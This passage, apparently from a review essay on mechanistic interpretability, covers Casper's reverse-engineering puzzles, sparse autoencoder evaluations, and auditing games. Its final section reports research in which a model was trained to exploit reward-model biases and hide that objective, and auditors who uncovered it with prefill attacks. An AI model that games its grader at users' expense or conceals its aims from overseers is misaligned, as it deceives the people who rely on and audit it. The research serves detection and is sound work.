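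For a stricter test they used causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research that Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. The method starts from the idea that an explanation of a network implies that some of its activations are interchangeable. Suppose a model receives three numbers, and a researcher thinks one part of it only checks whether the first is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) should then be equivalent for that part, since 5 and 8 are greater than 3. The researcher can run the model on the first input, give this part its activation from the second, and expect the same answer. If the explanation treats another part as irrelevant, that part can take its activation from any input.

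Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps at once as the explanation allows and measures how well the model still performs. If the explanation leaves out something important, some of the swaps should lower the model's performance.

In the image network, the 121 idle neurons could take their activations from any image. A detector that should have been active took its activation from an image with a similar score, and one that should have been inactive took it from any other image where it should have been inactive. With all these swaps, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same. Casper called the solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing.

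However, the hint made the puzzle easier than Casper intended. He admitted that it let one person find the rule just by playing with the model, without any mechanistic interpretability. He regretted giving it, but was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded anyway. They saw the 1-like shapes before they used the hint image, which supports his view. But the hint also gave them the exact image to compare with and, through its negative, the meaning of the second arm.

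This is awkward by the MIT group's standard, because someone using a simpler method had found the same rule. The mechanistic work added an explanation of which neurons did what, but the puzzle included no other task, such as repairing the network, where that explanation might have been useful.

### A rule for pairs of numbers

The second network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models. It received two whole numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 97.27% of the other half correctly. Casper later published the rule, which keeps a running score z:

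1. Start with z = 0, and add 3 if x² is less than 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² is less than 600√x.
3. Calculate x to the power 1.5, round it down and divide by 8. Add the remainder to z, then subtract 5.
4. If y is less than 133 − x and z is less than −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

Here is the rule applied to two pairs:

| Step | x = 10, y = 50 | x = 100, y = 20 |
|---|---|---|
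| 1 | 100 is less than 1,414, so z = 3 | 10,000 is not less than 894, so z = 0 |
| 2 | 2,500 is not less than 1,897, so z = 3 | 400 is less than 6,000, so z = −2 |
| 3 | 31 leaves remainder 7, so z = 3 + 7 − 5 = 5 | 1,000 leaves remainder 0, so z = −2 + 0 − 5 = −7 |
| 4 | z is not less than −3, so z = 5 | 20 is less than 33 and −7 is less than −3, so z = −1.5 |
| 5 | Label 1 | Label 0 |

The third step makes the labels change irregularly as x changes. With y = 50, the label is 1 when x is 10 or 11 but 0 when x is 12. For any fixed x, though, the label changes at most twice as y increases. When x is 16, the label is 0 if y is 0 or 1, then 1 up to y = 48, and 0 from there on.

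### What the transformer had learned

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of this rule in the network. They simplified their analysis by fixing the network's attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each position in the input passes to the others, at its average. The network still gave its original answer for 92.9% of pairs. What remained was roughly this:

answer 1 if a(x) + b(y) > s and c(x) + d(y) > t

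Here a, b, c and d are lists with one number for each possible value of x or y, and s and t are fixed thresholds. The formula matched 97.9% of the simplified network's answers and 91.5% of the full network's. When the same explanation was tested with causal scrubbing, the full network kept about 94% of its performance.

The lists contain no squares, roots or remainders. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised its training pairs in a compressed form and interpolated between them. If so, nobody could recover Casper's rule from the network's weights, because the network had never learned it.

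A rough calculation shows how well interpolation can do here. Imagine a program that labels each unseen pair by copying the nearest training pair with the same x. It would make mistakes only near a change of label, and would get on average about two-thirds of a pair wrong per change. Each x has about 56 unseen pairs and at most two changes, so the program's accuracy would be at least about

1 − (2 × 0.67) / 56 ≈ 97.6%

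This is slightly better than the network did. Its high score on unseen pairs was therefore no evidence that it had found the rule.

Interpolation may also explain why the network made mistakes only near curved boundaries between the two labels but did so well on the irregular bars that the third step produces, a question Casper thought the solution had left open. The network stores separate numbers for each x, so it can treat one value differently from the next without calculating a remainder. It is less accurate about the exact y at which a label changes, because the training pairs on either side only narrow it down.

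Heimersheim and Hobbhahn didn't see this as a defeat for mechanistic interpretability. They had wanted to know what the network was doing, and didn't expect Casper's rule to help anyone predict its answers better. Casper declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". He could have insisted that they find the rule, but one of the main points of the puzzle had been to show how hard the rule might be to find.

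For an engineer who has to use this network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn are right that the lists are more relevant than a rule the network doesn't follow. The lists are less successful as a replacement for the network, since the simple formula disagrees with it on about one pair in twelve.

### Do neural networks learn programs?

Casper drew a much broader lesson. He thought cherry-picked tasks had encouraged the belief that neural networks are fundamentally doing program induction, which means working out a program that generates the right answers. If they mostly interpolate instead, researchers shouldn't expect to find many neat algorithms like the one Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition. Casper therefore expected very limited progress from attempts to thoroughly understand larger networks on tasks nobody had hand-picked. He was also less hopeful about "microscope AI", the idea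 of learning about the world by studying a model that has learned about it.

One small transformer can't support all of this, but it does show that a network can perform well on unseen data without learning the rule behind the labels, and that a good explanation of the network may then reveal little about that rule. Casper also chose the first puzzle, though, and its image network had learned a simple, coherent method. His case also rested on theoretical work and the general difficulty of mechanistic interpretability. A study he later praised, in which skilled chess players learned useful concepts from AlphaZero, is evidence against his doubts about microscope AI.

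The transformer's task also favoured memorisation. The rule was deliberately arbitrary, the training data covered half of all possible pairs, and each number was a separate symbol, so the input didn't show that 31 comes after 30. A few lists of numbers would do, so the network didn't need to learn powers and remainders. A task with regular structure and too many possible inputs to cover in training might favour a general method more.

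A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street shows that reverse engineering can be hard even when a network is known to contain a program. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a network the firm built by hand to compute MD5, a standard function that scrambles text into a fixed-length code. A student called Alex spent days simplifying the network without identifying the function. He then considered what a puzzle-maker would probably choose, and noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times. Many scrambling functions repeat in this way, and when he compared several of them with the network's outputs, only MD5 matched. He could then match groups of neurons to variables in MD5, and even found a bug the firm didn't know about. But most of the work had gone into finding the right hypothesis, and the way he found it wouldn't help with a network that wasn't designed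 as a puzzle.

### A second account of the same transformer

Another researcher later analysed Casper's transformer independently and argued that it did have a coherent algorithm. On this account, the network stores whether the answer for each x is always 0, always 1, or changes once or twice as y increases, and roughly where any changes occur. Different neurons push the answer towards 0 or 1 over different ranges of y. Four of the 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers with all the others switched off, although the researcher had picked those four deliberately.

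In both accounts, the network adds a contribution from x to one from y and applies a threshold. The main factual disagreement is about attention. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to find nothing interesting there, but the second researcher found that one of the network's eight attention components carried much of the information about y. When that component worked normally and the other seven stayed fixed, the network gave its original answer for 97.1% of pairs, compared with 92.9% when all eight were fixed.

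The rest of the dispute is partly about words. The second researcher suggested that a network could have a coherent algorithm and still use interpolation to place the changes. That seems right, and it weakens Casper's sharp contrast between interpolation and program induction. But it doesn't make his rule recoverable, since a table of patterns and approximate changes contains no powers or remainders.

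The first account had passed causal scrubbing, but the second researcher suspected that it might be mostly wrong and admitted that the new one might be wrong too. Chan and colleagues, who developed causal scrubbing, had warned that it can't eliminate every incorrect hypothesis.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a model that is supposed to say whether two binary digits differ but always returns the first digit, so it is right half the time. Someone claims that it returns the second digit. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second digit fixed and swaps the first one freely. Many answers change, but the model is still right half the time, so the false claim passes. Checking individual answers would catch the mistake, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did this for the image network when they counted how many labels stayed the same. A vague explanation can also pass.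 The claim that part of a network sorts a list passes whichever sorting method the network uses.

Sometimes a great many explanations of the same network pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect whether two binary digits differ. They found 85 subnetworks that did the task perfectly, and could interpret each one as a set of logical steps in an average of 535.8 ways. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network, most of them incompatible with each other. A larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones had a similar problem.

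The criteria were lenient, since an explanation of a subnetwork didn't have to account for the neurons it left out. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn several tasks, at least up to four, so large models with many abilities may be less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, but also consider accepting several explanations if each one helps people predict or control the network. The second option is close to the MIT group's standard. An engineer could compare the two accounts of Casper's transformer by using each to predict the effects of editing the network.

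### What a secret rule can test

Casper's puzzles showed that people could reverse-engineer a network whose task someone else had chosen. The puzzles don't establish how often such attempts succeed, because nobody knows how many people tried and gave up, and both networks were tiny. Casper said that future challenges shouldn't be toy problems.

The outcome also depends on what counts as a solution. Casper had to decide whether an explanation without the rule deserved to win. In *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges*, Acelas avoided such judgements by having a computer score submitted rules or weights on held-out data. This is more objective, but a rule that gives the right labels can still be wrong about the mechanism, as the second puzzle showed. In Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles*, a monthly series that began in 2026, solvers know the task in advance, such as finding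 the largest number in a list, and only have to explain how the network does it. This avoids the problem of a rule the network never learned, but gives solvers a head start in forming a hypothesis.

*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, comes with a much stricter standard. ARC wants an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights that is at least as good as one obtained by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing. For one network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers used only a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. The largest network they thought they more or less understood had 32 weights. They also put substantial effort into a 432-weight network that finds the position of the second-largest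 of ten numbers, and worked out what several of its neurons did. ARC still counted it as not understood, because this knowledge didn't produce a good enough estimate.

Casper's puzzles also lacked a baseline, which they needed because one person solved the first puzzle by playing with the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues built a larger secret-rule test with several baselines. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, each with its own hidden rule. Every case listed ten facts, and the rule used between one and four of them. Another AI system was shown ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the rest. The test scored predictions of what the model would do, so a model that had interpolated posed no special problem.

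For models that hadn't been trained to explain themselves, predictions based on only the ten decisions were right 75.0% of the time. The best tool, a saliency method, raised this to 79.7%. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing didn't reliably improve accuracy. For models trained to explain their decisions truthfully, asking for the reason gave 81.8%, compared with 79.4% for the best tool.

Zhong and colleagues also tested an even simpler baseline, a program that tried many possible rules, kept those that fitted the ten decisions, and took a majority vote. It didn't use the model's internals, although it did use the general form of the rules. It did surprisingly well, scoring 77.1% for the models without explanations and 78.5% for models trained to give false explanations, almost the same as the best interpretability tool's 78.7%.

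## Scored forecasts and comparisons with simpler methods

Interpretability researchers had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the tools in Zhong and colleagues' test. Casper had doubts about SAEs, and in May 2024 he had already published numerical forecasts of what Anthropic's next paper on them would achieve. He scored the paper when it came out. Other researchers later compared SAEs with simpler methods on the same tasks, as his standard requires.

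### Ten forecasts about one paper

Casper made his ten forecasts on 5 May 2024. The Manifold prediction market question *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them in full. He was almost sure that the paper would show sensible-looking features, but thought it unlikely to show that SAEs could compete with other methods.

| Forecast | Probability | Met? |
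|---|---|---|
| People look at the inputs that activate some features and judge whether they make sense | 99% | Yes |
| Researchers pick features that seem interpretable, turn them up or down, and watch the effect | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked example shows that SAEs can do some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its SAE features beats cheap standard methods | 20% | No |
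| Running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 20% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data did cover | 25% | No |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that the SAE's training data didn't cover | 5% | No |
| An SAE detects abnormal inputs without any training for that task | 15% | No |
| Researchers train a model to withstand harmful changes to its SAE features | 10% | No |
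| Researchers make edits that they didn't choose to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), published on 21 May, described three SAEs trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, but roughly 65% never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

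Casper judged that the paper had met his first three forecasts and none of the others. Templeton and colleagues displayed the texts that most activated a feature, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples for each of four features. They acknowledged choosing those four because they were easy to interpret. They also adjusted the strength of features to see how the model's behaviour changed, most famously with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

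Scoring the third forecast took more judgement. The paper reported features connected with deception, bias and security flaws in code, and Casper accepted this as a proof of concept for a useful type of task. He didn't count it towards the sixth forecast, because nobody had removed a harmful behaviour and compared the result with that of another removal method.

### What the score measures

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each thing it did, where p was his probability for that thing, and took away p points for each thing it didn't do. Every forecast therefore costs the paper p points, and every success adds one:

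score = (number of things done) − (sum of all ten probabilities)

The probabilities add up to 3.74, so Casper had expected between three and four of the ten results. Three occurred, so the score was 3 − 3.74 = −0.74.

The score measures how the paper did relative to Casper's expectations, not how accurate his forecasts were. The paper would still have scored −0.74 if he had given all ten forecasts a probability of 37.4%. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. Casper's forecasts score about 0.02, so he predicted this paper's results very well.

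In *EIS XIII* he said that the paper had nevertheless "underperformed" his expectations. That is true, but only just. The seven forecasts that failed have probabilities adding up to exactly 1, so he expected one of them to come true on average. If the seven were independent, the probability that all of them would fail was

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.33

The chance of this disappointing result was one in three by Casper's own numbers. The pattern of results is more informative than the total, because the paper did the three things that earlier interpretability papers had already done and none of the seven that would have been new. Casper had made that distinction two weeks before he saw the paper, so he could not have chosen it to fit the results.

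### The charge of safety washing

Casper also asked why Anthropic kept publishing this kind of work in the name of safety. He complained that the company made sweeping claims and promoted each paper heavily but didn't submit its interpretability work to peer review. He noted that the paper left out research on interpretability illusions, such as a BERT neuron that seemed to mean something different in each dataset. These complaints and the lack of baseline comparisons led him to suspect safety washing.

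Casper thought the publicity had already done harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the UK parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Commenters on *EIS XIII* replied that the firm, not Anthropic, had made this false claim. Olah had told the New York Times that many challenges remained, and the paper said it was unclear whether its measures captured what the researchers cared about. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought that a headline claim such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misunderstanding.

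Other readers defended the research itself, arguing that nobody had known whether SAEs would work on a large commercial model and that outsiders couldn't have run the experiment. But several shared Casper's concern about hype. One argued that overrating results is especially bad in a field meant to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Another had looked up the feature for AI systems escaping human control and found closely related text among its weakest activations. An alarm based on this feature might miss such text unless its threshold was close to zero. Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that it was hard to measure how reliably a feature responds to everything it is supposed to represent.

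One commenter asked why changing a model's behaviour through its features didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that the researchers had chosen the behaviours after seeing which features they had, whereas he wanted them to start from a fixed list of edits. He added that they hadn't compared the results with fine-tuning or any other way of editing a model. He admitted that a fair comparison would be difficult, since an SAE requires a lot of computing before anyone makes the first edit.

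Casper's criticisms of the paper are stronger than his suspicion about motives. A company that wanted good publicity might have published this paper, but so might one that wanted to do basic science first and apply it to safety later.

### The next forecasts

In October 2024 Casper made eight new forecasts about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. This time, every forecast required SAEs to compete with suitable baselines:

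- He gave 60% to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that the SAE's training data covered.
- He gave 20% each to finding new inputs that make a model fail and to detecting anomalies.
- He gave 15% each to fixing a behaviour that the training data clearly didn't cover, to fine-tuning through SAE features, and to making arbitrary edits.
- He gave 10% each to using SAE features in latent adversarial training and to making a model robust against harmful behaviours missing from the training data.

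Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected to the phrase "next SAE paper". Shah said that if his team got a good result on any one of the eight tasks, it would probably write a paper about that result alone. It might also publish a negative result or a success on another task. The forecast probabilities for the eight tasks added up to 165%, and Shah thought the total should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from DeepMind. Shah recommended forecasting what would happen by a certain date instead.

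Casper answered that 1.65 successes in one paper didn't seem crazy to him, but promised not to complain much if the paper did one thing really well. But under his scoring rule, a paper that perfectly accomplished one of the eight achievements would have scored 1 − 1.65 = −0.65, almost as bad as Anthropic's score in May. A careful experiment with a negative result would have scored −1.65, the worst possible score, even though the field badly needed such experiments.

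Manifold's question about the original ten forecasts was whether researchers would publicly achieve at least eight of them by 26 May 2025, with a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The question's creator presumed that they hadn't, invited objections, and resolved it as "no" on 2 June. We learn little from this outcome because three of the ten had already happened, so "yes" would have required at least five of the seven that Casper considered unlikely.

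Neel Nanda had posted a more useful question, asking whether anyone would use SAEs or a similar technique on a practical task within a year and beat the baselines. When Casper wrote about the question in October 2024, forecasters put the chance at 63%. Casper thought this was too low and guessed that Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind were already working on such a task.

### Detecting harmful requests

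He correctly predicted the work but was too hopeful about its result. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda and Shah, reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at recognising harmful requests. The team had trained a large public collection of SAEs, so it had good reason to want them to do well.

The researchers used Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. They hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's safeguards. They also wrote harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks.

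An ordinary probe can use every number in the model's activations, including those that match only coincidental patterns in the training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features has fewer opportunities to rely on such patterns, so the team expected the SAE probes to work better on new jailbreaks.

Instead, the ordinary probe did better. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the familiar kind of request and over 0.999 on the new kind. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

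The SAE lost information, which was part of the trouble. When the researchers trained a probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones.

SAEs did help the team find a fault in the data. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions and the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. The team corrected this before the final comparison, so the ordinary probe benefited from a correction that the SAE had prompted. The researchers thought they could probably have found the fault without an SAE, given more time.

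Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that the experiment tested the wrong thing. He said even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. Nanda replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, and that he would have accepted a result slightly worse than the probe's. He thought a clear gap suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concept.

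Smith and colleagues conceded much of Marks's point. They were no longer sure that an ideal SAE should perform best, since "harmful intent" may be a fuzzy mixture of many things. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority, partly because of this experiment and partly because other groups were getting similar results.

### A test on 113 datasets

One of those groups, with Nanda as its senior author, tried to find any kind of classification problem where SAEs would help. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had been on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They compared SAE probes with five standard classification methods, all using the same model's activations.

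The study tested whether a hypothetical engineer would do better with SAE probes added to the available methods. For each task, the engineer would pick the method that was most accurate on a validation set, then use it on fresh test data. The study used this procedure rather than counting which method did best on each task because, with so many SAEs to choose from, one would sometimes win by luck. With plenty of good data, the engineer would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly.

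The researchers tested whether SAEs would be more useful when data was poor. They cut the number of training examples to as few as two, and made one answer much rarer than the other. The SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in either case. When the researchers randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples, ordinary logistic regression still did better on average than the SAE probes.

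It also did better on eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data. One was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after they were translated into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all, even though its label was "mentions of living rooms".

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology. Their probes used the whole text, while Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the whole-text approach on 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAEs beat the baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then built an ordinary probe that could also use the whole text, and the figure fell to 8.7%. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results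 for SAEs kept disappearing once the researchers had looked hard for a strong baseline.

The result was more mixed on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One SAE feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and through it the researchers noticed sentences that the dataset had wrongly labelled grammatical. Logistic regression could also find such sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on them, probably because logistic regression was trained on those wrong labels. The two were about equally accurate overall, so the feature must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

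Kantamneni and colleagues didn't regard their work as a verdict on SAEs in general. It covers one type of task, and someone might still design a better SAE probe. They thought anyone designing one should put as much effort into improving the baseline.

### Changing what a model writes

A probe only detects a concept, while Casper's second test of usefulness involves changing the network. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested both abilities on 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For the second, called steering, each method had to make the model work a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

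score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that scores 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the other two criteria gets 1.5 overall. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't succeed by making the model write nonsense about bridges.

The table gives each method's average results. A dash means that Wu and colleagues didn't test the method on that task.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
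|---|---|---|
| Prompting: ask a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT: train small changes to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA: train a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1: learn one direction for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
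| SAE feature, chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs at both tasks, and so did ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented. None of the methods that work on a single direction came close to prompting on the larger model.

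The test was somewhat unfair to SAEs because the 500 concepts came from automatic labels for SAE features. If a label was wrong, the SAE scored lower, while the other methods were unaffected because they learned the concept from 144 examples. When Wu and colleagues used those examples to choose a better feature, the SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. This closed most of the gap, although counting words did about as well. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

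The probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, so finding a concept in a model doesn't guarantee control over it. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, using ten easy topics, including coffee, chess and yoga. The logit lens, which translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary and needs no training, generally did better than SAEs and probes. Bhalla and colleagues attributed the SAEs' performance partly to bad labels. Prompting again beat all the interpretability methods, because changing the activations often made the text less coherent.

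LoReFT's second place complicates the conclusion that interpretability lost. Christopher Potts, a co-author of *AxBench*, had argued to Casper that this family of methods showed interpretability research could produce something competitive, because experiments on the insides of networks had inspired it. Casper found the argument useful but wasn't convinced. He said the experiments had suggested a general idea for fine-tuning, but the methods didn't use any specific discovery about a model's mechanisms.

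SAEs have since done better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the feature labels were the main problem and replaced them with tags, such as "baseball", that users attach to posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each feature, they looked for a tag that appeared on the posts where the feature was often active and was missing from the others. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with the 50 best-matched features that passed their other checks. On several of the site's forums, the SAEs did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but still worse than prompting.

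This is good evidence that bad labels had made SAEs look worse than they were, but weaker evidence that SAEs now match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier study, where it was an average over 500 randomly sampled concepts, while the SAE scores came from hand-tuned selection of the best matches. Prompting did better on the new, simpler labels than on the old ones, and LoRA might have too. The method also needs a large set of labelled texts, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering through features a form of "controlled damage" to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

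### Removing a bias without labels

The best case for SAEs may be a problem that lacks the labels other methods need. Casper had pointed to one such problem in his May forecasts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, which uses human judgement to help remove an unwanted signal from a classifier.

Suppose a classifier must identify people's professions from short biographies, but all the nurses in its training data are women and all the professors are men. It may learn to detect gender instead. The usual remedy is to collect biographies of male nurses and female professors, but these may not be available. With SHIFT, researchers find the SAE features that most affect the classifier's answer. A person then examines what each feature responds to and switches off those that seem to be about gender.

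The person has to know that gender shouldn't matter, but doesn't need any examples that separate gender from profession. Casper thought this was "pretty great", even though it was a toy task with a known bias and a small model. It resembled real debugging, where people may not know exactly what they are looking for.

Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a simpler method, later did well on the same task. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on a harder one. But he maintained that the argument for SHIFT held. Deleting a few words can't separate "say what is true" from "say what the human believes is true", since the two lead to the same answer whenever the human is right. If people can't tell when they are wrong, they can't build a dataset to separate the two either. Marks knew of only one other technique that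 could work under these conditions, and it was arguably also a form of interpretability.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise often, because interpretability takes a lot of effort and the same effort might produce the missing data. That seems right for gender in biographies but much less obvious for a model that tells people what they want to hear. SHIFT therefore has a plausible use for which there are few alternatives, though its best-known success was on a task where another method was available.

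### Latent adversarial training

Casper and Hadfield-Menell had also been working on a way to fix hidden faults without understanding them. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. This helps only with the kinds of input that the search can find. In 2024 Casper, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues proposed latent adversarial training as a defence against failures that developers haven't foreseen. It searches for harmful changes to the model's activations instead:

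1. Run the model on an ordinary input as far as one of its middle layers.
2. Find the small change to that layer's activations that makes the output worst.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change, and repeat.

In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

average over inputs x of [ max over changes δ, with size at most ε, of loss(x, δ, θ) ]

The limit ε keeps the change small enough that the model might be able to handle it. In the classifier with the "bullfrog" trojan, for example, a change to the activations might have the same effect as the smiley emoji. Training against that change could then weaken the trojan, even if nobody discovered the emoji.

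This makes latent adversarial training a natural baseline for repairs based on interpretability. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that changing a language model's activations along a simple direction could control fairly cleanly whether it refuses a request. Yu and colleagues then used this finding in adversarial training. In October 2024 Casper reported that Yu and colleagues' method had not outperformed a version of latent adversarial training by Sheshadri and colleagues. Knowing how the model represented refusal had apparently not led to a better defence, though Casper had an interest in the result and gave no figures.

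This comparison also leaves out that latent adversarial training may remove a fault without revealing what it was, whereas the question-mark feature showed researchers at Google DeepMind exactly what was wrong with their data. Casper thought the two approaches could be combined by making the harmful changes to SAE features instead of raw activations. In May 2024 he thought that someone should try this and that he might do so himself, but in both sets of forecasts he gave it a 10% chance of appearing in the next big paper.

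## Auditing games with language models

In most of the comparisons that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Someone checking a new model for hidden faults usually doesn't know what to look for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says SAEs are still good at suggesting unexpected explanations.

Auditing games test this kind of open-ended search. One group trains a hidden behaviour into a language model, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. As with trojans in image classifiers, the test has a known right answer, but the investigators have no list of options to choose from.

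### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. Since people can't rate every answer, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to imitate the ratings, then train the chatbot to score well with it. A chatbot that has information about a flaw in the reward model might learn to exploit the flaw at users' expense. Its answers could look fine while it pursued the wrong goal. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* compares judging a model by its apparent behaviour to King Lear's mistake of trusting his elder daughters' flattery.

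Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, created this fault in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. They invented 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong and a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model wrote documents about them, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. Many cited a fictional Oxford study. After training on these documents, the model knew about the biases but didn't yet exploit them.
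2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five.
3. They trained it to keep quiet about this, partly by including prompts designed to extract the secret.

The five held-back biases tested whether the model had learned a general aim or just 47 habits. It began to exploit them too, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It also acted on new biases described in a prompt, and did this more when the prompt attributed them to reward models than to other judges, such as mathematicians. Versions trained without the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour. This is good evidence that the model had the objective the investigators were supposed to find.

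### Four teams

Four teams then investigated the model. They were to explore freely, then explain why it ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, a habit that was one of the held-back biases. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the 52.

| Team | Access | Methods that mattered | Researcher-hours to the discovery |
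|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAE features and prefill attacks | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, training data, no SAEs | Prefill attacks and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Inputs and outputs only | None succeeded | Gave up after more than 70 |

One researcher made Team 1's discovery by giving the model a sentence that described the assistant as an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which SAE features became active. One feature responded to text about reward-model biases, and the training texts that activated it most included the invented documents.

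Team 2 chatted with the model and noted its odd habits, such as ending an unrelated answer with a film recommendation. The team looked for features that were active when the model changed the subject like this. Finally, the team listed the habits in a single prompt, and the eighth most active feature was one for reward-model biases.

Team 3 used a prefill attack, writing the first words of the model's reply and letting it continue. The words imitated private notes in which the model reminded itself what not to mention. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which were good search terms for the training data. The team had just found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that the document-writing model had overused, but Marks and colleagues are confident that searching for the terms from the continuations would also have worked.

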